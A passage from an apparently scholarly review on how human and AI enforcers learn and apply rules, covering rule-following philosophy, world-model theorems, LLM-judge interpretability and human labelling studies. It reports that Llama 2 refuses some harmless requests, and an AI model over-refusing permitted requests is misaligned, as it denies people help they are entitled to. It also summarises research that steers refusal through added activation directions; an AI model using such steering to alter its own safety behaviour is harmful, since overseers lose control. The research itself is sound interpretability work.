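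After only one violation the odds would be 2 to 1, which is weak evidence. Yet Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that participants in the earlier study needed only one example to infer that a rule covered only actions. The size principle is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. People may have an inborn tendency to read rules this way. Ayars and Nichols suggest instead that people have learned a general expectation, called an overhypothesis, from the many rules they already know. Similarly, someone who has emptied several bags of marbles, each containing only one colour, can guess the colour of the next bag from one marble. Both explanations predict that one example would be enough, so this finding does not show which is right.

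In *Rational Rules* (2021), Nichols also tries to explain how people come to believe that anything a system of rules does not forbid is allowed. This default settles many cases that no example resembles. A pupil who had inferred it would expect a new kind of clothing to be allowed, while a pupil who had seen the same verdicts but believed that only approved clothes were allowed would expect it to be forbidden.

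*Learning social rules* objects that someone can learn a rule's scope in this way without understanding the rule. Someone who asks why fire doors must stay shut will see that an open door lets smoke through no matter who propped it open, and may conclude that the rule should also cover people who walk past an open door. The commentary makes the same point about laws that gave the vote to men but not women. A learner could work out the scope of such a law perfectly from examples, but would have trouble finding a purpose for the distinction. The objection does not show that people in the experiments reasoned badly, since their task was to infer what the rule was, not what it should have been. But knowing a rule's purpose gives an enforcer a reason to judge a new case one way or the other, which a list of violations may not provide.

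### Whether a written rule escapes the problem

Kripke's argument applies to the handbook as much as to the photographs. The handbook's written ban on outdoor clothing seems to cover a heated coat, but the head of year learned the words "outdoor clothing" from a finite number of uses. If none of them involved a heated coat, the sceptic can suggest that she has always meant outdoor clothing without a battery. A definition would only give him more words to ask about, as in Wittgenstein's regress of interpretations.

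Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, argue that machines face the same difficulty, because any rule people give them can be interpreted in endless ways. In one of their examples, American football players invented the "flying wedge", in which the whole team linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged. No rule forbade it, but it was dangerous and left little room for skill, so the game's authorities banned it. Badea and Artus conclude that people interpret rules using values that the rules do not contain.

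The flying wedge supports a weaker claim than this. Nobody had to interpret the existing rules strangely to use it, because everyone could agree that the rules did not mention it. It shows that rule writers fail to foresee things, as Hart argued about the toy car in the park, but it does not show that the meaning of the rules was open. Badea and Artus also recommend showing machines what to do instead of only telling them. That may well help, but the demonstrations would be another finite set of examples.

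Written rules are also underdetermined, but they have a large practical advantage. The school may have judged only four garments, but its teachers have met the word "outdoor" thousands of times outside discussions of uniforms. A written rule lets them use that experience to judge a new garment. Pupils have had much the same experience with the word, so they will usually agree with their teachers about what it covers. The advantage is smaller for a word such as "smart", which people apply to clothes in very different ways.

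Text can also state what examples only suggest. No finite set of permitted blazers could prove that the school sets no limit on badges, but an English speaker can learn this from the phrase "any number of badges". The sentence "Hoods make no difference" would have corrected the caretaker without any new examples.

Someone who has been told a rule must still apply it correctly. Barman and colleagues tested whether language models could do this with addition. They gave the models a written procedure for adding two numbers column by column, then increased the number of digits. The accuracy of Qwen3-32B, one of the larger models in the test, fell from 90 per cent for five-digit numbers to 39 per cent for 35-digit numbers, while Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82 per cent to zero. Even at five digits, Qwen3-32B followed the written procedure correctly in only 24 of the 90 sums it got right.

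The researchers also trained smaller models on examples of addition. Lucie-7B, trained on numbers of up to 30 digits, got 98.6 per cent of new sums in that range right, but only 13.6 per cent when the numbers were one or two digits longer. Qwen3-0.6B, trained on numbers of up to 20 digits, got no sums right at 23 or 24 digits. When the researchers gave it information about which digits belonged in the same column, it got 34 per cent of those sums right. That information did not include how to carry, so the improvement came from a better starting assumption about how to extend what it had learned.

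Kripke's argument does not predict that anyone will get a sum wrong, although Barman and colleagues regard the sudden drop in accuracy as what the quus problem predicts. The person Kripke imagined correctly answers 125, and his sceptic would have the same doubts about a model that had never made a mistake. A person adding 35-digit numbers by hand might also slip without meaning anything unusual by "plus". The researchers acknowledge that their tests do not fully separate trouble representing long numbers from trouble applying the procedure. They used open models well short of the strongest available in 2026, and they accept that tools might extend a model's range. Their results better support a practical warning that developers who give an AI judge a clear policy still have to check that it follows the policy, including on cases longer or stranger than the ones they first tried.

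## Whether getting new cases right already amounts to representing the standard

Suppose a school uses photographs of permitted and forbidden clothes to train a camera-equipped door, which then classifies every new garment correctly for a year. It is natural to conclude that the door has learned the dress code, because it is hard to see how else it could have done so well. Philosophers have argued for this conclusion, and researchers in cybernetics and AI have proved theorems that seem to support it. Researchers can also inspect the internals of some AI judges to check whether they represent the standard.

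### The argument from patterns

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), the philosophers Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued against the particularist claim that moral judgement does not depend on principles. In one of their examples, people who hear only that someone broke a promise judge the act wrong. They change their minds if they learn that she had to break it to save a life, and change them back if they learn that many more people died as a result. Each fact that changes their verdict can be stated without using a moral word.

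People learn the word "wrong" from a limited number of cases, then apply it to new ones and mostly agree. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argued that if wrong acts had nothing in common, nobody could learn the word from examples. They concluded that wrong acts must share a pattern, and that this pattern is the principle even if nobody can state it.

The first half of this argument is very strong. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 kinds of garment. If the school had decided on each kind by tossing a coin, a newcomer who had seen its verdicts on 100 of them could only guess at the rest, and would get about half right. Her chance of getting at least 95 of the next 100 right would be less than one in a billion billion. Anyone who does that well is relying on some regularity in the school's verdicts.

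Many particularists reply that there is a pattern, but that only people who have moral concepts can see it. Kind acts have their kindness in common, but a list of their non-moral features would look like a jumble. Philosophers call this the shapelessness thesis. In *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013), P. S.-H. Tsu explains that Jackson, Pettit and Smith thought the thesis conflicts with the platitude that a word applies to things because of what those things are like. Tsu finds no compelling argument against the thesis. Guarini's network is some evidence against it, because the network learned its verdicts from largely non-moral descriptions. But its cases were very simple, and the pattern might not extend to the rest of moral life.

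Dancy accepts that people can learn to handle new cases from old ones. According to *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, he allows that a principle may emerge from this experience and serve as a "reminder" of the importance a property can have. He and his critics therefore agree that people handle new cases correctly, but disagree about whether a principle enables them to do so.

The argument shows that the cases have a pattern, but not that the enforcer represents it. In the first week of term, the caretaker's verdicts were all correct, but he was following a different rule from the school's. An enforcer that compares garments with stored examples succeeds only if similar garments usually get the same verdict. It therefore depends on a pattern too, but it may have no state that stands for outdoor clothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes a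 view on which acts are right or wrong only because of their relation to principles, and a good judge is someone who can follow those principles in her mind. This would connect judging well with representing the standard, but it does not rule out other ways to be a good judge.

### A test for tacit knowledge

The philosopher Gareth Evans (1981) proposed a test, which Martin Davies later developed, for whether someone tacitly knows a theory. Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into a hundred sentences, such as "John is bald". One theory of the language lists the meaning of each sentence separately and has a hundred entries. Another has 21 entries, one for each name and each predicate, plus a rule for combining them. Each sentence has the same meaning under both theories, so a speaker who understands all hundred sentences fits both, as with Quine's two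 grammars.

Evans thought the theories differ in what they imply about causes. If the speaker has a single state for the name "John", that state helps explain why she understands all ten sentences about John. She could understand "John is happy" the first time she heard it, if she had met the name and the predicate in other sentences. If an injury destroyed the state, she would lose all ten sentences together, whereas someone who had memorised the list could lose one and keep the rest. Davies added that if she discovers that "John" names a different man, she should reinterpret all ten sentences at once.

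Wright (1986) explains in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project* that, on this account, a good theory of what a speaker knows has to reflect the causal structure of the physical states behind her dispositions, presumably in her nervous system. A record of correct answers cannot reveal that structure, but changing one answer and seeing whether the others change too might.

### Retraining an enforcer on one garment

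Suppose the door stops parkas, raincoats and trench coats, and allows cardigans and blazers. The school retrains it on photographs of parkas marked "allowed", then checks its other verdicts. If the door had stored a separate verdict for each kind of garment, only its verdict on parkas will change. If one state produced all its refusals, it may also let raincoats and trench coats through.

A door that classifies by similarity would behave differently again. Suppose it stores four examples: a parka and an overcoat that the school stopped, and a cardigan and a blazer that the school allowed. A raincoat is at distance 1 from the parka, 2 from the overcoat and 3 from each of the other two. A trench coat is at distance 1 from the overcoat and 3 from the rest. Under the generalised context model with c set at 1, the door has an 83 per cent chance of stopping the raincoat and an 81 per cent chance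 of stopping the trench coat. If the school relabels the parka as allowed, the chance falls to 22 per cent for the raincoat but only to 71 per cent for the trench coat, because the raincoat's verdict depended more on the parka.

This test can show that there is a common cause without showing what the cause represents. If every coat at the school had a hood, a door that responded to hoods and a door that responded to outdoor clothing would react to the retraining in the same way. To tell these doors apart, the school would also need to try something like the hooded blanket or an overcoat without a hood.

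The test can also miss a rule that an enforcer has. When the supply teacher hears that the school now allows scarves, she lets scarves through and goes on stopping coats, just as someone with a memorised list would. She has added an exception without changing her idea of outdoor clothing. Correcting a belief behind her verdicts would be more informative. If she stopped padded gilets because she thought people wore them only outside, and then learned that many people wear them at their desks, she ought to change her mind about every gilet she had stopped for that reason.

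### The good regulator theorem

Some researchers have tried to prove that success requires an internal model, whatever the enforcer is made of. The oldest result is from cybernetics, the study of control systems. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator that responds to the states of a system, as a control tower responds to aircraft. They counted regulation as successful if it made the outcomes as predictable as possible. They measured this by entropy, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and one bit if two outcomes are equally likely.

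Conant and Ashby's proof starts by supposing that an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same state of the system in two ways that lead to different outcomes. By using one response more often, the regulator could make the overall probabilities of those outcomes more unequal. This would lower the entropy, so the regulator could not have been optimal. All its responses to a given state must therefore produce the same outcome, and the simplest optimal regulator makes only one response to each state. Conant and Ashby called this regulator a model because its actions correspond to the system's states. They accepted that other optimal regulators might not be models, but described those as unnecessarily complex.

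This is a very weak sense of "model". Suppose the caretaker locks the classroom door and leaves every pupil in the corridor. The outcome never varies, so its entropy is zero, and he makes exactly one response to each kind of clothing. By the theorem's definition he is a perfect regulator and a model of the pupils' clothes, although he has not looked at them. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) also objects that a regulator which always does the same thing would qualify.

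As johnswentworth (2023) explains in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Conant and Ashby proved that an optimal regulator without needless noise is equivalent to one that first works out the system's state and then acts on it. A regulator can be equivalent to such a device without working out the state itself, so the theorem does not establish much about the regulator's internal workings either.

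### Theorems about adapting to change

More recent theorems use a stronger sense of "model" and require more of the agent. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, studied agents whose decisions don't affect the situation they are judging, which includes classifiers and most enforcers. They proved that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it still decides nearly as well as possible after a wide enough range of changes to that environment. For small shortfalls in performance, the possible error in the model grows in proportion to the shortfall.

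The proof shows how an observer could reconstruct the model from the points at which the agent changes its decisions. Suppose a teacher has to stop sealed bags that contain outdoor clothing and allow the rest, and scores a point for each correct ruling. The share of bags that contain outdoor clothing is q. Someone tells her that he has replaced a share p of the bags, chosen at random, with bags of indoor clothing. She should go on stopping every bag until q × (1 − p), the share that still contains outdoor clothing, falls to one half. If she switches to allowing them when p reaches 3/8, she must be treating q as 0.5 / 0.625, or 80 per cent. The observer can therefore work out what she knows about the bags without asking her or opening one.

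This result applies to the caretaker. If manufacturers began sewing hoods onto indoor clothes, or stopped putting them on coats, an enforcer could keep judging well only if it had learned how hoods relate to outdoor use. It needs very little of this knowledge to judge well for one term, but would need a lot to judge well through every such change. The proof assumes that the enforcer knows which change has taken place, but in practice it often won't.

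Richens and colleagues proved a related result about agents that pursue goals over several steps, such as reaching one place and then another. If an agent achieves its goals nearly as often as the best possible agent would, its choices determine a model of its environment. If P is the true probability that an action has a certain result, the model's estimate of P is off by at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). Here n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is the largest proportion by which its success rate falls short of the best possible. When P is 0.5 and δ is 0, the error is at most 0.1 with goals of 51 steps and 0.05 with goals of 201.

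In a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, the researchers recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals. They also proved that agents pursuing only immediate results don't need such a model. An enforcer that gives one verdict and moves on to the next case resembles those agents, so the 2024 theorem fits it better than the 2025 one.

Neither theorem is about learning a standard, because Richens and Everitt assume a known and fixed measure of success, and Richens and colleagues give each goal to the agent. With a dress code, this is like telling an enforcer which verdicts would be correct in which circumstances, then proving that it must learn facts about clothes. A theorem about norms would need a standard that varies and is hidden from the enforcer, which would have only evidence such as which pupils the other teachers stop. Researchers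 could then ask whether an enforcer that judged well under many standards must encode the differences between them. If a norm is a pattern of other people's disapproval, as Leibo and colleagues define it, then it is part of the environment and the 2024 proof might extend to it fairly easily. But if a whole staff can be wrong about its own dress code, an enforcer could model their disapproval perfectly without having a model of the standard.

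The word "contain" in the title of the 2025 paper is also too strong for what the theorem proves. Richens and colleagues show that an outsider could calculate the model from the agent's choices, but they say this does not show that the agent uses it. Someone could also work out the dress code from a printed table of 1,024 correct verdicts, so the table would "contain" the dress code in the same sense. Researchers would have to examine the inside of an enforcer to find out whether one of its states encodes the standard and produces its verdicts.

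### Probes and interventions

Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers, called activations, as the network turns its input into a verdict. Researchers record the activations for many labelled cases and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from them. If the probe does well on new cases, the activations contain information about the label, but the network may not use that information to reach its verdict. Richens and colleagues add that it can be unclear whether the knowledge lies in the network, in the probe or in the two together, because the probe was also trained on labels.

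Researchers test whether a state matters by changing it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a common method, activation patching. The researcher runs the network on one input that produces the behaviour and another that does not, copies some activations from the first run into the second, and measures how much of the behaviour returns. For example, suppose the network's probability of stopping a garment is 0.9 for a parka and 0.1 for a cardigan. If copying activations from the parka run raises the cardigan's probability to 0.7, it has restored three-quarters of the difference. The result can mislead if the researcher copies several related features at once, or puts the network into a state that would never arise naturally.

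Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, applied both methods to language models that judge other models' answers. One test used LLMBar, a benchmark in which the answer that looks better is worse. The verdicts of 50 judges matched human labels only 45.6 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. A probe on the same judges' activations matched the labels 84.6 per cent of the time.

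Choosing the shorter answer is right 79.9 per cent of the time on this benchmark, so most of that improvement could have come from using length as a shortcut. The researchers therefore removed the influence of length and other surface features before training the probe. It still reached 68.6 per cent, compared with 50.7 per cent when they shuffled the labels. The judges' activations thus held some information about which answer was better that did not show up in their verdicts. But on two further tasks, in which a judge scored one answer at a time against a rubric, the probe had no advantage over the judge's own score.

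Mukherjee and Sitaram also intervened on 41 of the judges. Patching could typically change the verdict starting about 58 per cent of the way through the network, but they could not read the verdict directly from the activations until about 91 per cent. Some judges favoured an answer because of its position. Switching off a few components linked to this bias reduced it by 33 to 54 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for components chosen at random. The researchers could also remove the judges' length bias, but this alone did not bring the verdicts closer to the human labels.

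They distinguish between finding information in a network, showing that a change to the network alters its verdict, and showing that the network used the information to reach its verdict. They claim to have established only the first two. The distinction matters because an internal representation, as defined at the start, has to cause the enforcer's verdicts. A caretaker who could tell a coat from a dressing gown if asked, but who went on stopping people in hoods, would have the relevant information without enforcing the standard.

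### Common causes inside a network

Evans's test requires a shared cause behind different verdicts. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to one. The study tested five open models on five kinds of judgement, including grammar, similarity of meaning and the quality of answers. One model, Gemma-3-12B, rated two matching sentences 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked if they were similar. The researchers traced which parts of each network affected its ratings and which affected its yes-or-no answers, and called the overlap between the two a "latent evaluator".

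Switching off the connections in this shared part made the models' ratings collapse across the tasks, much as losing one state for "John" would affect ten sentences. The damage also extended beyond judgement. When the researchers disabled the shared components in Qwen2.5-7B, its score on a test of clinical knowledge fell from 78 to 48 per cent. Disabling an equal number of random components lowered the score further, to about 20 per cent.

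Feldhus and colleagues also copied the shared part's activations from a run where a model was giving a top rating into one where it was about to answer "No". In Qwen2.5-7B, this reversed at least 99 per cent of the answers on four of the five tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed 4 per cent on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, and none on restaurant and shop reviews. They think that in models where the copying reversed few answers, the judgement is usually present but later parts of the network fail to pass it on. They acknowledge that the shared part may instead work differently for different answer formats in those models. So far, a common cause is well supported in Qwen2.5-7B but doubtful in other models.

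Identifying a clear common cause does not establish what it represents. As *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out, an experiment can show that an internal state has an effect without showing what the state means. A state that raises a judge's ratings might represent quality, or something that usually accompanies it, such as fluency. To tell which, researchers have to find cases where one is present without the other.

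Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for separate representations of harm and refusal in AI models. Models usually refuse harmful requests, so a state that leads to refusal might represent harm or simply the decision to refuse. They averaged a model's activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones, and took the difference as a "harmfulness direction". They found a "refusal direction" in a similar way, using activations from a later point in the input. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction to the activations for harmless requests made the model refuse up to 94 per cent of them, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100 per cent.

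To separate harmfulness from refusal, the researchers asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. For a harmless request the correct answer is "No", which is also a word of refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction pushed the models towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The harmfulness direction therefore seems to affect the models' judgement of whether a request is harmful, while the refusal direction mostly affects how they respond.

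Some harmless requests sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill the lights in a room. Like the hooded blanket, they have a surface feature that suggests the wrong verdict. Llama 2 refused some harmless requests, but its activations for them were closer to its activations for other harmless requests than to those for harmful ones. This is good evidence that the activations track something closer to harm than the refusals do. But harm is a broad idea that the models could have picked up from ordinary text. An overseer trained on cases labelled under a particular policy might also represent only this broad idea, and not the policy. Harmless content that the policy forbids would make it easiest to tell which of the two it represents.

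## How people judge violations, with and without the rule in front of them

Researchers can copy an internal state from one AI judge into another. They can't do this with teachers, but they can give some people a rule, ask others only about the facts that the rule mentions, and compare the verdicts. If enforcing a standard only required finding the facts and applying the rule's wording to them, the two groups should agree.

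### Four invented codes

Balagopalan and colleagues made this comparison with four codes they invented after looking at real ones. An item broke a code if it had any of three features.

| Code | Features that break it |
|---|---|
| Clothing for an office or school | A lot of bare skin; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt |
| School meals | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
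| Dogs in a block of flats | Large size; poor grooming; an aggressive appearance |
| Comments in an online forum | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language |

The researchers collected 2,000 items for each code, using photographs for the first three and short texts for the last. They recruited 3,373 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and 20 people judged each item in each condition. One group never saw the code and answered a yes-or-no question about each feature of an item, such as a photograph of a meal. The researchers recorded a violation if any answer was yes. The other group read the code, decided whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their decision.

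More items counted as violations when people answered only factual questions. The share of people whose answers made an item a violation differed between the groups by an average of about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments, and about 20 for meals and dogs. Suppose 12 of 20 people say that a plate of pasta with a little salad has less than a full serving of vegetables. With a gap of 20 points, only eight of 20 people in the other group would say that it breaks the code. The groups' verdicts differed significantly on 3.5 per cent of the comments, 37.8 per cent of the meals, and 63 per cent of the meals that people found hard to agree on.

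Part of the gap might come from asking three separate questions. If someone has a one in ten chance of wrongly saying yes to each, the chance of at least one wrong yes is 27 per cent. But the people who had read the code were also less likely to tick 11 of the 12 individual features, so they apparently had a different threshold for saying a feature was present.

They might have done so because they knew more about the situation. An outfit that shows a lot of skin for an office may not show much for a beach. The researchers asked a third group the factual questions and told them the context, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school. This group's answers still differed significantly from the verdicts of people who had read the code. For comments, adding the context increased the share of items with a significant difference from about 4 to 10 per cent. In smaller checks, verdicts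 did not differ significantly by whether people judged compliance or violation, or by whether they gave their reasons before or after the verdict.

### The benefit of the doubt

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they know they are judging a violation. Mistakenly calling a medium-sized dog large is usually harmless, but ruling it too large for the building could force someone to give up a pet. They did not test this explanation directly, though it fits the direction of their results.

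These findings count against having one person or system find the facts and another apply the rule. A school canteen that worked this way would reject meals that most people would allow after reading its policy. Requiring more agreement on the facts, such as 15 people out of 20 calling a food fried, may not fix this, because the researchers found that the groups still differed at a range of thresholds. More precise criteria would be a more promising solution. A limit of 20 kilograms would leave less room for leniency than the word "large", though the researchers say that the effect of subjective wording still needs study. They also chose items that arguably had at least one of the forbidden features, so the gap would probably be smaller in a canteen where most meals were clearly acceptable.

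This result gives some support to philosophers who regard enforcement as a practical skill. The meals policy contained no instruction about doubtful cases, yet people who read it handled such cases differently from people who only reported facts. Defenders of rules could reply that these people were following a second, unwritten rule to allow anything doubtful, and that the school could add this rule to its policy. The experiment cannot distinguish a skill from an unwritten rule. It also cannot separate the effect of reading the policy from the effect of being responsible for a verdict, because the two groups differed in both respects.

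Leniency is also sometimes wrong. The researchers treated the verdicts of people who had read the code as the ones an automated system should reproduce. That is reasonable for an invented meals policy, but if a school banned nuts because of a pupil's allergy, its canteen staff would be wrong to allow a biscuit that might contain nuts, even if most of them judged it acceptable.

### What classifiers learned from each group

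The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on either the factual answers or the verdicts of people who had read the code. They tested the classifiers on items held back from training, counting those verdicts as correct. The classifiers trained on factual answers were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. Their accuracy fell by about as much as when the researchers corrupted 20 to 40 per cent of the labels or discarded 50 to 95 per cent of the training data. For comments, switching to a larger language model improved accuracy by 2.1 per cent, while training the smaller model on labels from people who had read the code improved it by 5.5 per cent.

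None of these classifiers was given a code. They learned to predict the verdict and the three features from labelled items, and the better ones learned from labels by people who had the code in front of them. This supports the view that examples can be enough for the enforcer, since a classifier could learn people's leniency without anyone describing it. But whoever labels the examples has to judge them against the standard. A developer who wants a classifier to enforce a policy should therefore show the policy to the labellers and ask whether each item breaks it.

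Developers may save money by reusing labels collected for another purpose. Balagopalan and colleagues strongly suspect that this is standard practice, though companies disclose too little for them to prove it. A label such as "contains obscene language" may be accurate and still be a poor guide to whether a moderator would remove the comment. The researchers recommend that developers publish the questions they asked their labellers.

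The test items came from the same collections as the training items, so good results on them do not show how a classifier would treat a kind of meal that was not in the photographs.

### Knowing the rule and remembering the cases

People who know a rule can still be influenced by cases they remember. The psychologists Scott Allen and Lee Brooks showed this in 1991 by giving people a rule for sorting pictures of imaginary animals into "diggers" and "builders". The rule was based on how many of a few listed features an animal had, and it always gave the right answer. After some practice, people sorted new animals that each closely resembled one they had already seen. Sometimes the rule put the new animal in the same category as its lookalike, and sometimes in the other. Thibaut and Gelaes (2006), in *Exemplar effects in the context of a categorization rule*, report that people in these experiments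 were faster, more accurate, or both when the categories matched.

Allen studied the effect further in his doctoral thesis, *Episodic Specialization of Classification Rules*. People usually noticed their mistakes immediately, which suggested to him that they had kept the rule and were using it as a check. When they concentrated on accuracy, they took much longer but still had more trouble with the misleading animals. When he asked what had caused their errors, fewer than half mentioned similarity to earlier animals. The effect disappeared when he replaced the pictures with written lists of features.

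A head of year might have the same experience with the hooded blanket. She knows it is indoor clothing, but it looks like a parka she stopped yesterday, so she starts to send the pupil back to the cloakroom and then corrects herself. If she instead read "fleece, sleeves, hood, for wearing on a sofa" on a form, she might not hesitate.

The psychologist Ulrike Hahn and her colleagues thought that Allen and Brooks's rule had encouraged people to judge by similarity. Suppose a school banned any garment with at least two of three features: a hood, padding and a waterproof shell. Teachers could apply that rule by asking how closely each garment resembled a typical winter coat, which has all three. In *How Similarity Affects the Ease of Rule Application*, Hahn, Prat-Sala and Pothos (2002) therefore used a rule that could not be applied this way. A drawing belonged to the category only if it had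 all three of these features: a central cross, a curly line on top and a triangle pointing downwards on each side.

The participants saw 12 drawings that fitted the rule, then judged 96 new ones. Half of the new drawings fitted the rule and half did not, and half of each kind closely resembled one of the 12 examples. Anyone who judged by resemblance alone would have been wrong about half the time, but the participants were wrong only 7.6 per cent of the time, so they must have been using the rule. Yet among the drawings that fitted the rule, they made 46 errors on those that resembled an example and 61 on those that did not. Correct answers took an average of 1,005 milliseconds for the first group and 1,070 for the second (Brumby and Hahn, 2007, *Rules and Exemplars in Categorization*).

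Practice made people faster overall but did not clearly reduce this difference. That may be partly because the experimenters showed them the rule and the 12 examples again after each block of trials. In a later version, the computer told people after every drawing whether they were right. Errors fell to 4.9 per cent, but people were still 115 milliseconds slower when a drawing that fitted the rule did not resemble an example. When the rule mentioned only the triangle, the 2002 experiment found no clear effect of resemblance, but a later experiment by the group found one.

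These effects were small and limited to drawings that fitted the rule. Resemblance to an example did not make people significantly more likely to accept a drawing that broke the rule. The closest parallel in a school would be a handbook that bans outdoor clothing and illustrates the ban only with hooded coats. Teachers who understood the ban perfectly might be a little slower to stop a pupil wearing a coat without a hood, and might occasionally miss one. The school could reduce this risk by choosing illustrations that have nothing in common except that they all show outdoor clothing.

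Researchers disagree about how much control people have over the influence of remembered examples. Hahn, Prat-Sala and colleagues (2010), in *Exemplar similarity and rule application*, concluded from four experiments that the effect is mandatory and beyond conscious control. Allen had found that people had some control, since they could hold back from relying on similarity when he changed the rule so that past experience gave the wrong answer for nearly every animal. He also suspected that similarity becomes more important with practice for some common kinds of material, but Thibaut, Gelaes and Murphy (2018) found no consistent shift towards remembered examples as people learned more. They did find conditions in which the same person used both rules and examples. "Mandatory" therefore seems too strong, although people clearly find it hard to ignore what they remember.

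The results in Brumby and Hahn (2017), *Ignore Similarity If You Can*, suggest that people do not simply switch between using the rule for most items and their memory for a few. A computer simulation chose one of these methods for each drawing. When it always used the rule, it made two errors on average and answered only 5 milliseconds faster if a drawing that fitted the rule resembled an example. When it always used memory, it was 199 milliseconds faster on such drawings but got about half of all drawings wrong. A mixture of the two could match people's results when nobody told them whether they were right. But when the simulation received feedback, it learned to stop using its error-prone memory, and the difference in speed shrank. People who received feedback kept the difference while making few errors.

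The results count against the similarity model, in which people enforce rules only by comparing cases. Someone who did this with equal weight on every feature would have done no better than chance on Hahn's drawings. The model's formula could reproduce the participants' judgments if nearly all the weight went to the three features in the rule, but the participants had learned which features mattered from a sentence. The results also count against the idea that someone who grasps a rule judges by nothing else. They fit Allen's suggestion that practised people reach a verdict by eye and use the rule to check it. That is close to the practical-skill view, except that Ryle's expert did not need to consult the rule separately, whereas Allen's participants seem to have relied on it to catch mistakes that practice had caused.

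### Enforcing a norm after one demonstration

The participants in these experiments were told a rule and then influenced by examples, but young children sometimes enforce a norm that nobody has told them. In a 2008 study by Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, adults taught two- and three-year-olds a simple game. A puppet then did something else with the same objects. The children, especially the older ones, objected if the puppet was supposed to be playing the game, but not if it did the same thing outside the game. They had evidently learned where the rule applied, although the adults had helped by naming the game and telling them how it went.

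Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, tested whether three-year-olds would treat an action as the correct one without being taught it or told that it was correct. In one task, an adult put a block on a board and pushed it into a gutter with a suction cup. A puppet later tilted the board so that the block slid into the gutter. Each of the 64 children saw four tasks of this kind. If the adult had handled the objects as though he knew them, the children protested in 2.5 of the four tasks on average. If he had seemed to be making up the action on the spot, they protested in 1.1. It made no difference whether he had addressed the child or worked by himself at another table.

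The children apparently inferred from the adult's confidence that this was how people did it. But Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, found that some children protested even without that cue. An adult rummaged in a rubbish bag, laughed at what she found, and used a branch to pull a piece of bark towards her. The puppet also pulled the bark, but held the branch differently. The 48 three-year-olds protested in an average of about 0.9 of four tasks when the adult had acted deliberately, and 0.2 when she had seemed to act by accident.

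Even after a deliberate action, the children protested less than a quarter of the time, though the researchers think some may have been too shy to speak up. The researchers also counted several kinds of response as protest, including "You should not do it this way!" and "He does it differently!" The first clearly appeals to a norm, but a child who told the adult the second may only have been reporting a difference.

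The adult and the puppet made the same movements whether the demonstration was accidental or deliberate, so a child who only compared movements would have protested equally often in both conditions. The children must also have considered what the adult meant to do, which suggests that they were forming an idea of how people ought to act. This gives some support to the view that enforcers need an internal representation of the standard. It also fits Brandom's claim that people can treat an action as wrong before anyone has stated a norm against it, although these children, unlike the creatures he imagined, could already talk.

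One example was enough for some children to start enforcing a norm about pulling bark with a branch, but they were mistaken, because nobody had such a norm. Hart's boy in the church did not know which details of his father's action mattered. The children who protested seem to have decided that the way the adult held the branch mattered. They also reversed the assumption Nichols describes, that whatever a system of rules does not forbid is allowed. They behaved as if the only permitted way to pull the bark was the one they had seen.

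An adult enforcer who learned in the same way would stop a pupil in a cardigan because the first pupil she saw was wearing a blazer. Her verdict would come from an assumption she already held. It would help her to see another pupil whom the school had allowed to wear something different, or to be told that the blazer was optional. People who think examples are enough can accept this, because they usually have many examples in mind, including violations. But even many examples will correct an enforcer's starting assumptions only if some of them show those assumptions to be wrong.

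### One standard for thousands of moderators

An enforcer who works alone can be lenient or swayed by memory and still treat people fairly if she errs in much the same way each time. When thousands of people enforce the same standard, they also have to judge cases in the same way as each other. In *The New Governors* (2018), an account of how online platforms moderate speech, the legal scholar Kate Klonick described how Facebook dealt with this problem.

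Facebook's early moderators had about a page of guidance. It listed things to delete, such as pictures of Hitler and naked people, but did not explain what they had in common. For anything else, moderators relied largely on whether a post made them feel bad. From about 2009 the company replaced this loose standard with detailed written rules. Klonick attributes the change to rapid growth in users and posts, the spread of users across more countries, and the company's increasing reliance on teams of moderators with different backgrounds.

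The first arrangement resembles the practice that Brandom and Turner argued about. A few colleagues in one office can overrule each other until their reactions agree, but this is much harder for moderators who work in different countries and never meet. One may find a photograph of a couple kissing offensive, and another may see nothing wrong with it. Both can honestly report how they feel, so a supervisor can't decide between them if the instruction is to remove whatever feels bad. The supervisor can decide by checking the photograph against a rule that lists what a picture must show to be removed.

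This is the best support for an explicit representation in the evidence from people, though it concerns the needs of an organisation more than those of any one enforcer. The evidence is also historical. Klonick relied on interviews and company documents, and did not measure how often moderators agreed before and after the change. Facebook changed its training and supervision as well as its rules, so any gain in consistency may have had several causes.

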